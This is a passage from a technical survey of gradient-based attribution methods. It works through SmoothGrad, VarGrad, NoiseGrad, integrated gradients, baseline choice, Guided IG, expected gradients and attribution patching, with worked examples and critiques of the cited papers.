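Blurring the finished map across neighbouring pixels is a different operation from SmoothGrad and takes less computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared the two on grids of images from different classes, measuring how much of the attribution fell on the right image. Blurring did better for integrated gradients and, except in ResNet-18, for gradient times input. It also let some attribution leak into neighbouring images, which lowered the scores on another test.

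Other smoothing functions are possible too. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou and colleagues treat SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of mollification, the standard technique for smoothing a function by averaging it against a narrow bump. They prove that the estimate is correct on average and converges as the number of samples grows. The shape of the bump determines the limit, and the distribution of the samples determines how fast the estimate converges. Their definition requires the bump to be zero outside a bounded region. A Gaussian doesn't meet this requirement, but its tails shrink fast enough for the argument to work.

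On a measure of how well the map falls on the labelled object, SmoothGrad scored 0.704 with Gaussian noise and lower with four other noise distributions, down to 0.675 for a heavy-tailed one. The plain gradient scored 0.641, so the choice of distribution matters less than whether one averages at all.

### A local regression

Stein's lemma also connects SmoothGrad to LIME, a popular method that perturbs an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Suppose we fit a straight line b + w · ε to the outputs f(x + ε), choosing b and w to minimize the average squared error. At the minimum, the derivative of the error with respect to w is zero, so

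E[ε (f(x + ε) − b − w · ε)] = 0.

The term with b is zero because the noise has mean zero, and E[ε (w · ε)] equals Σw. So w = Σ⁻¹ E[ε f(x + ε)], which is the formula in Stein's lemma. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad returns the slopes of the linear function that best fits f over the noisy copies.

Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any invertible covariance matrix. They state the lemma for functions whose slopes exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. Those conditions would include the step function, so the lemma also needs f to have no jumps. Their variant of LIME, C-LIME, uses continuous features and Gaussian noise. It leaves out ordinary LIME's weighting of samples by distance, its penalty that favours simple explanations, and its default step of sorting feature values into bins. The equivalence therefore doesn't apply to LIME as most people run it.

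They tested the result on one synthetic and two real datasets with 2 to 15 numerical features, using small networks with 10 units per hidden layer. The two methods' explanations had nearly converged after about 100 perturbations. C-LIME would be far less practical for images, because the number of samples it needs in theory grows at least in proportion to the number of input features.

The regression shows that the noise average is the slope of the best linear fit to the network at the scale σ, but even the best fit can be poor. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, the slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and the best line is flat. SmoothGrad returns a slope of zero without measuring how poorly that line fits.

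Agarwal and colleagues also prove that these explanations are robust, meaning that nearby inputs get similar explanations. The expected explanation changes at a rate of at most a constant times G/σ, where G is the length of the largest gradient, regardless of the number of input dimensions. They give the constant as 1/2, which is too small. For |x|, where G is 1, the averaged derivative changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ at zero. The correct constant in general is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The explanations are still robust with this constant, but the robustness is a property of the blurred function, because a larger σ makes explanations more alike for any network with bounded slopes, however erratic the network is.

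### A series of higher derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, deny that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around x and average the terms. Odd powers of the noise cancel, and with one input the result is

E[f′(x + ε)] = f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

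They see the original gradient here plus a series of higher derivatives, but no term that corresponds to smoothing. They conjecture that higher derivatives are related to sensible explanations.

The sine function shows that the two accounts agree. Each pair of extra derivatives multiplies the ripple's slope by −1000². With σ = 0.001, the series multiplies the ripple in the slope by 1 − 1/2 + 1/8 − 1/48 + …, which adds up to exp(−1/2), or about 0.607, the same factor that blurring gives. The higher-derivative terms together are the smoothing, so we should not expect a separate term for it, and Seo and colleagues find none.

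The series version is less useful when the blur is strong. At σ = 0.005, the terms grow to about 30,000 before they start to shrink, although their sum is almost zero, so cutting the series off early would give a very inaccurate answer.

The series can fail completely for rectifier networks. Every higher derivative is zero inside a linear region, so the series predicts that averaging changes nothing. But for the saturated function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 1 raised the average slope from 0 to 0.16, because some noisy copies crossed the corner. For ReLU(x) at x = 0, the average slope is 0.5, while the derivatives in the series don't exist. Blurring and regression give the correct average slope in both cases because they use the function's values on the far side of the corner.

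Seo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and reply that neural networks can closely approximate smooth functions. But two functions with close values can have very different derivatives. The third derivative of the rippled function, for example, reaches 10 million. So for a rectifier network, the filter and the regression, but not the series, describe what SmoothGrad computes. Separate tests are needed to establish that the blurred function faithfully represents the network, because none of these accounts does so.

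### Absolute values, squares and variances

Researchers often want an unsigned map, and the result depends on whether they discard the sign before or after averaging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the average of absolute slopes is not the gradient of any blurred model. For the rippled function at σ = 0.005, averaging the signed slopes and then taking the absolute value gives 1. Taking absolute values first gives 6.4, because the upward and downward slopes of the ripple no longer cancel.

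Squaring each slope before averaging has a similar effect and gives 51. VarGrad instead takes the variance of the slopes across noisy copies, which is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

VarGrad(x) = E[g²] − (E[g])², where g is the slope at a noisy copy.

Here that is 51 − 1 = 50. VarGrad therefore measures the variation in slope that SmoothGrad is meant to remove. In a linear model, such as the two investments worth 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, slopes never vary, so VarGrad gives both features a score of zero although they account for the whole output. For |x| at zero, SmoothGrad gives a score of 0 and VarGrad gives a score of 1.

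Seo and colleagues describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient, and here the series leads to a correct conclusion. Adding a linear function to f shifts every slope by the same amount, so the variance doesn't change. VarGrad's maps are often sparse and attractive, but they show where a network's sensitivity changes under noise, not how sensitive it is.

### Noise on the weights

NoiseGrad perturbs the network's weights instead of the input. It multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient at the original input, and averages the gradients over many perturbed networks. A related method, FusionGrad, perturbs both the weights and the input. With 50 samples of each, it needs 2,500 gradients for one map.

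By the same reasoning as before, NoiseGrad estimates the gradient of an average network, whose output is the mean of the perturbed networks' outputs. This avoids grainy inputs, but the explanation describes a family of networks that nobody trained or deployed.

Zhou and colleagues, in their axiomatization, compared these methods on image classifiers. With Gaussian noise, they found:

| Method | What it perturbs | Gradients per map | Localization | Sparseness |
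|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Nothing | 1 | 0.641 | 0.559 |
| SmoothGrad | Input | 50 | 0.704 | 0.520 |
| NoiseGrad | Weights | 50 | 0.686 | 0.566 |
| FusionGrad | Both | 2,500 | 0.709 | 0.328 |

Localization measures how well a map picks out the labelled object, and sparseness measures how concentrated the map is on a few pixels. SmoothGrad achieves most of the gain in localization. FusionGrad adds 0.005 to the localization score but requires fifty times the computation, and its maps are much more diffuse. Neither measure tests whether the network relies on the highlighted pixels.

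### Reducing the cost

Fifty samples take fifty forward and backward passes, and the sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this trade-off with a method called SmoothDiff. A network's gradient is a product of Jacobians, one for each layer. The Jacobian of a linear layer is the same for every noisy copy, so SmoothDiff splits the expected Jacobian across the network and averages only at the nonlinear steps. They report that it runs more than a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad.

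Splitting an expectation this way is not always exact. Suppose a path passes through two rectifiers that are each on for half of the noisy copies. If they are always on together, the path is open for half of the copies, but multiplying the two separate averages gives a quarter. A layer-by-layer method avoids sampling error in the final gradient, but correlations between units can introduce a bias that more computation of the same kind won't remove.

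*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) presents a related method that replaces the hard on-or-off gates in the backward pass with soft ones computed from a formula, so it doesn't need repeated noisy runs. It can also be combined with SmoothGrad, which suggests that the two methods don't remove exactly the same variation.

### Noisy copies and the training data

An image with 10% or 20% random noise looks unlike the photographs the classifier was trained on. Training does little to constrain how a network behaves on such images, yet SmoothGrad relies on them entirely. In Stein's formula, the result comes from the outputs at the noisy copies, and the output at the original image has no weight of its own.

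Those copies are also further from the input than the phrase "around the input" suggests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to 150,528 values moves an image a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. Almost every noisy copy lies close to that distance from the original. Brightening every pixel by a tenth of the full range would move the image equally far. In any single fixed direction, however, a copy typically moves only 0.1, so averaging over the copies blurs only over a short distance in that direction.

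Some of the copies are not valid images. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, ran SmoothGrad with 20% noise on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph had some that did. They blame these values for the grain that remains in a SmoothGrad map even after 100 samples.

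AdaptGrad, an alternative to SmoothGrad, gives each pixel its own noise scale, equal to the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the valid range, divided by about 2.24. In three image classifiers, AdaptGrad's maps were slightly sparser than the plain gradient's, and SmoothGrad's were slightly less sparse. In VGG-16, the sparsity scores were 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.542 for the plain gradient and 0.533 for SmoothGrad. This doesn't show that out-of-range values made SmoothGrad's maps less sparse, because AdaptGrad also changes the amount of blurring. A mid-grey pixel gets a noise scale of about 22% of the range, while a pixel at the very end of the range gets no noise.

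Training on noisy images would make the noisy copies familiar to the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that such training also sharpened the maps, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent ones. But training with noise produces a different network, so it can't help explain one already in use. Another option is to use noise that resembles natural variation, such as brightness shifts that affect neighbouring pixels together. The general form of Stein's lemma allows any invertible covariance, so the average would still be the gradient of a blurred function.

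The objection is strongest when a researcher chooses σ by how the map looks. For a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports the best maps at a σ 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, no value gave a sharp map. At the σ chosen for MNIST, the noise is so much larger than the differences between digits that swapping one digit for another barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. By the robustness bound, the average must then be almost the same for every digit. The map can therefore look clean while containing very little information about the digit it is supposed to explain.

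## Averaging along a path: integrated gradients

The gradient at a saturated input can be close to zero even though the output changed a great deal between a baseline and that input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, so it includes the slopes from before the output flattened.

### Definition and completeness

Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The score of feature i is

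IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. To derive it, write the output as a function of position on the line, g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ.

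When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right side becomes the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). This still holds for a rectifier network, despite its corners, as long as the line only crosses them and doesn't run along one.

In the toy network σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 3), with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the scores are 0.302 for x₁ and 0.151 for x₂. They sum to 0.453, the effect of removing both features, whereas gradient times input gave a total of 0.75. But removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 0.381, which is more than its score.

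For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the true change in output. SmoothGrad at x = 2 with σ = 0.2 still returns about 0, because the corner is five standard deviations away and only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million lands on the sloping side.

SmoothGrad does better on a different kind of function. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)),

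again with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on the line, so the sine is always at the same point of its cycle. The slope in x₁ is 11 all the way along, and the slope in x₂ is −9. Integrated gradients returns 11 and −9, which correctly sum to 2, although setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1.008. With enough samples, SmoothGrad at σ = 0.005 gives both features a slope of 1, because the noise moves x₁ and x₂ separately. A path average smooths out only the variation it meets along the path.

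### What the axioms establish

Completeness is a weak requirement by itself. A method that gave the entire output difference to the first pixel would satisfy it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* therefore adds other axioms:

- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
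- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

Both steps of the paper's argument for integrated gradients turned out to be wrong as stated. The first is that only path methods, which integrate slopes along some path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness and the first three axioms. The second is that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry.

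The first step borrows a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as its inputs rise, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper's counterexample integrates gradients along a path on which a feature reverses direction. This method satisfies the axioms but can produce negative scores for a function that never decreases, which no average over one-directional paths would do.

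Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving features towards their input values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Integrated gradients is one of these methods, and so is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order.

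The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have matching values. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a different path otherwise. The paper calls this example artificial and still recommends straight lines as the simplest choice. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) restore uniqueness by also requiring that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. They prove three other characterizations from different axioms.

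These theorems show that anyone who accepts a particular set of axioms must use integrated gradients, but not that the axioms suit a particular question. Completeness and linearity are also the premises of an impossibility theorem about what attributions can reveal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is smaller all along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* concedes that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

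### Dividing an interaction

The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows how much the division depends on the path. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 6. The slope in x₁ equals x₂, so along the straight line it rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in x₁ gives x₁ a score of 3, which leaves 3 for x₂.

If x₁ changes first and x₂ afterwards, x₂ is still zero while x₁ moves, so the slope in x₁ is zero and x₁ receives no attribution. The slope in x₂ is then 2 over a distance of 3, so x₂ receives all 6.

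| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 6 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 0 |
| Curve with x₁ = 2t and x₂ = 3t² | 2 | 4 |

Every row sums to 6. If we draw the paths in a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high, the score of x₁ is the area below the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. We can therefore divide the 6 in any proportion by bending the path. Removing features doesn't settle which division is right, because setting either one to zero lowers the output by the full 6.

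Integrated gradients scores add up exactly to the difference in the network's output between the baseline and the input. When features interact, each feature's score depends on the choice of a straight-line path as well as on the network. If the features' effects add, so that f(x) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), every path gives the same scores.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients along a straight line divides the output of a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs at 2, x₁ receives 100/101 of the output and x₂ receives 1/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this more equitable than the Shapley value's equal split, although setting x₂ to zero still removes the entire output.

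The division can also change abruptly. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, the input (1.01, 1) gives x₁ a score of 1.01 and x₂ zero, while (1, 1.01) gives the reverse. At (1, 1) the scores don't exist, because the line from the baseline runs along x₁ = x₂, where the slopes are undefined. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with rectifiers or maximum operations there may be no fixed limit on how fast the scores change with the input.

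### Numerical integration

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. For the saturated function above, taking the slope at the end of each step gives a score of 0.8 with 10 steps and 0.98 with 100. Taking it at the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with 10 steps, so the error depends on the integration rule as well as the number of steps.

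By completeness, the scores should sum to f(x) − f(x′), so if they don't, more steps are needed. A matching total doesn't guarantee that the individual scores have converged, because the sum depends only on how steeply the output changes along the line. Slopes that cancel between pixels add nothing to the total, so errors in those slopes don't affect it.

### Choosing a baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, black objects get a score of zero, just as they do with gradient times input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that any other constant colour has the same problem. It also gives the medical example of a model that predicts patient risk. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would get a score of zero.

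A baseline should represent the absence of information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends one that gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding. But a low output isn't enough, because a tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero, and using that picture as the baseline would mix features of the microscope into the explanation.

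The baseline also affects how the method divides an interaction between inputs, even when the total stays the same. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the output difference at 6 but changes the scores from 3 and 3 to 1.5 and 4.5.

One option is to choose a baseline that differs from the input only in the feature of interest. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a counterfactual baseline, a version of the patient's scan without the disease. It proves that with a perfect counterfactual, only the diseased parts could have nonzero scores. In its experiments, attribution quality fell gradually as the baseline moved from the true counterfactual, through generated approximations, towards zeros.

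The theorem follows from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), since a perfect counterfactual matches the scan everywhere else. It therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the disease. A hospital's label in the corner of the scan would appear in both images and get a score of zero, even if the network were using it. A counterfactual baseline is suitable for studying how the disease changed the output, but not for finding out whether the network uses something else.

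### Slopes from the flat part of the line

Integrated gradients averages slopes from both before and after the output saturates. To measure how much each part contributes, Miglani and colleagues split the line for each photograph at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, then computed scores for the two parts separately. By completeness, the second part's scores sum to only 10% of the total. Yet in Inception-v3, the vector of those scores was on average 2.5 times as long as the first part's. The ratio was 1.8 in ResNet-50 and 1.7 in VGG-19.

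As in the example with scores of 11 and −9, large positive and negative scores can nearly cancel in the sum and still dominate the map. In Inception-v3, the full map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the flat part and 0.63 with the map from the rising part, where 1 means the same pattern.

Miglani and colleagues then tested a variant, Split IG, that uses only the rising part. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means the ranking better separates the pixels that matter from those that don't. In Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the rising part, 0.249 for the full method and 0.157 for the flat part. The order was the same in the other two networks. Because the test and the scores use the same zero baseline, the results don't show whether Split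 IG would also do better if pixels were removed another way.

### Noise along the way, and Guided IG

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace much of the noise in these maps to gradients that point away from the path. They found that the full gradient was often about ten times as long as its component along the path. Because gradients at different points on the path were correlated, the remainder accumulates on irrelevant pixels rather than averaging out, as it would if its direction changed randomly.

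Guided IG adapts the path to the network. At each step, it considers the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes. This delays pixels with steep slopes, because their slopes may shrink before they move. Completeness still holds, as it does for any path, but linearity generally doesn't, because the path for a sum of two networks need not match the path for either one.

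The test compared the method's scores with human annotations of the object. The measure of agreement is 1 if every pixel on the object ranks above every pixel off it, and 0.5 for a random ranking. Some versions of the method required the path to pass through 20 points on the straight line, called anchors.

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
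| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retinal scans, Inception-v4 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG was much worse on the retinal scans, though that set had only 165 images. On ImageNet, averaging ordinary integrated gradients over noisy copies of each photograph scored 0.773, higher than Guided IG alone. Combining the two scored 0.776, and Kapishnikov and colleagues infer that they probably remove the same noise.

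Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility. A second test shows the network only the highest-scoring regions and measures how quickly its confidence recovers. The gain on this test was smaller, from 0.499 to 0.516 in Inception, or to 0.551 with 40 anchors.

A third test uses a path that goes from an image through two random points and back to the same image. Kapishnikov and colleagues define the correct score as the average over all possible paths, which is zero for a closed loop because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 loops in Inception, the mean squared error was 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for integrated gradients and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Guided IG. The errors arise because the scores depend on the path. For the product x₁x₂, a path from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (2, 3), then straight back to (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of −3 and x₂ a score of 3, even though it ends where it started.

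Avoiding steep slopes can also distort how credit for an interaction is divided. For x₁x₂, again going from (0, 0) to (2, 3), x₂ has the smaller slope after the first tiny step, so the exact form of Guided IG's rule moves it all the way to 3. It gets almost no credit, and x₁ then moves and gets nearly all 6. If the endpoint were (2, 2), the slopes would stay tied and each feature would get 2, but at (2, 2.01), x₁ would again get almost everything. The method can thus make a map cleaner by concentrating a shared effect on one feature.

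### Staying near realistic inputs

The images on a straight line are usually unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a line from a zero baseline starts where training does little to constrain the gradient. This makes saturation harder to deal with, because most of the logit's rise happens early on the line, where the photograph is still faint. Averaging over only this part avoids the noisy gradients near the real image but relies entirely on gradients at unfamiliar images.

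The problem also arises in models of physical systems. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average climate state, a common baseline for such models, may never occur. Even a line between two possible states can pass through impossible ones, where the model may have unrealistic sensitivities.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reviews several methods that replace the line with a more realistic path. One gradually removes blur from the image. Another, Manifold Integrated Gradients, follows the shortest path through images a generative model has learned to produce. This path avoids some unnatural images, but the explanation then depends on the generative model as well as the classifier. The product example still applies, since two realistic paths can divide an interaction differently.

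FRInGe defines the reference by the network's predictions rather than by an image. Starting from the photograph, it takes small steps towards inputs for which the network gives every class the same probability, and integrates the slopes along this route. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests on six ImageNet classifiers, it improved most clearly on one measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and was only competitive on the others. An input that leaves the classifier undecided may not look empty, which is also the concern with adversarial baselines, although FRInGe penalizes fine-grained changes to the image. Its scores add up to the change in the network's output from the route's endpoint to the photograph, even if the predictions at the endpoint are not quite uniform.

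*IG2* (2024) changes both the baseline and the path. It uses gradients to construct a counterfactual baseline and a path that leaves the saturated region quickly. This may be a sensible baseline for explaining why the network chose one class over another, but it differs for each input, which makes scores from different inputs harder to compare.

### Expected gradients

Rather than choose one baseline, expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many, usually drawn from the training data:

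EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))],

where each sample uses a random baseline x′ and a random position α on the line. The scores sum to f(x) − E[f(x′)], the difference between this output and the average output over the baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that this average converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples.

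Averaging over baselines avoids giving zero to every pixel of one fixed colour, but a feature at its average value still gets zero in a linear model with weights wᵢ, where the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ]). *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. This can happen because backgrounds differ between real photographs, so background pixels rarely match the baseline.

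The choice of baseline distribution can change what expected gradients measures. With baselines drawn from Gaussian noise around the input, it measures curvature around the input, by Stein's lemma. It multiplies each slope by the noise alone, so for a linear model every score averages to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that the formula with these baselines resembles SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, but the resemblance is misleading. For x² at x = 3 with σ = 0.1, expected gradients gives −0.01, while SmoothGrad times the noisy input gives 18.02.

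*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws the baselines from the line between x′ and x, and proves that this is equivalent to a single path integral with weights that increase towards the input. With evenly spread baselines, the saturated function gets a score of 0.25 instead of 1, because the extra weight falls where the slope is zero. The 0.75 difference is the function's average value along the line minus its value at the original baseline.

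*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out that all these averages still evaluate the network one sampled input at a time. Its method, Reveal-IG, instead tracks how the network's expected output changes as information about the features gradually becomes available. The user therefore has to choose how to model missing information rather than which baseline to use.

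### Tests against the network's behaviour

Integrated gradients has exposed faults in neural networks. When *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The finding didn't depend on exactly how the method divided credit between features.

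Comparisons between baselines are less conclusive. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ranked pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images and removed the highest-scoring ones. Baselines from the training data or uniform noise did well, but a blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Scores on this kind of test therefore depend partly on whether the method and the test represent missing pixels in the same way. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random noise.

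Looking at the maps is no substitute for testing them. The same article describes a digit classifier trained on images whose top-left corner encoded the correct digit. An edge detector produced a more convincing picture of the digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied on it.

In language models, a path average doesn't necessarily improve on the gradient at the input. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating German into English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients did worse than gradient times input in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task, about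 the same in four and slightly better in one. On last-word prediction with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, integrated gradients scored 0.67, against 1.12 for gradient times input and 0.23 for random removal.

One possible reason is that the test removes at most a fifth of the tokens, while a path from an empty baseline changes all of them together. Much of the average therefore comes from inputs far from any that the test uses. The path can also start from the activations of another meaningful prompt, as in some versions of attribution patching.

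## Attribution patching: derivatives in place of interventions

Researchers can replace a single activation inside a language model and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching uses derivatives to predict the results of thousands of such replacements at once. Researchers can check any of these predictions by running the actual replacement, which makes attribution patching an unusually clear test of the single-point derivative.

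### Activation patching

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. This task is known as indirect object identification, or IOI. The original prompt is the clean one and the altered prompt is the corrupted one. The procedure has three steps:

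1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but replace one activation with its saved value.
3. Let the run continue, and measure how far a chosen number, the metric, has moved.

Nanda's metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, doesn't affect this difference. With these prompts, the parts of the model that detect English or predict that a name comes next behave much the same in both runs, so they have little effect on the comparison.

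Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer. Patching the corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for that answer. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two attention heads can supply the answer, restoring one of them is enough, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

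The method's main drawback is that each replacement needs its own forward pass. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processes a 1,024-token prompt.

### The first-order estimate

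Let m(a) be the metric as a function of one activation, a, in the clean run. Replacing a with its corrupted value a′ changes the metric by m(a′) − m(a), and the first-order Taylor approximation of this change is

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇m(a).

Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. One forward pass on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

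Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same estimate to edges, the connections between components. In a transformer, the input to a component v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Patching the edge from u to v changes u's term in that sum for v alone, while every other component still reads the original. The estimated effect is

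(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs and ∇ᵥm is the gradient with respect to v's input. A single gradient at v therefore gives scores for all the edges that lead into it. Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top ones as a circuit. They call the method edge attribution patching, or EAP.

EAP doesn't work with every metric. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far patching moves the model's predictions from the original ones. This divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so the unpatched run is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

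### The Docstring comparison

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real interventions on the Docstring task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. The slope was 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope alone doesn't support that reading. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. The estimates and the true effects are therefore about equally spread out, and the slope is low mainly because the points are scattered widely around the line.

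Individual edges give better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues took one outlying edge and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean end overestimated the rise. Other outlying edges behaved the same way. The concave function g(λ) = 2λ − λ², for example, has a slope of 2 at λ = 0 but rises by only 1 as λ goes from 0 to 1.

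### Useful rankings from poor estimates

Despite these errors, EAP did better overall than ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time using real patching. Syed and colleagues tested how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out for three tasks. EAP did best on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third.

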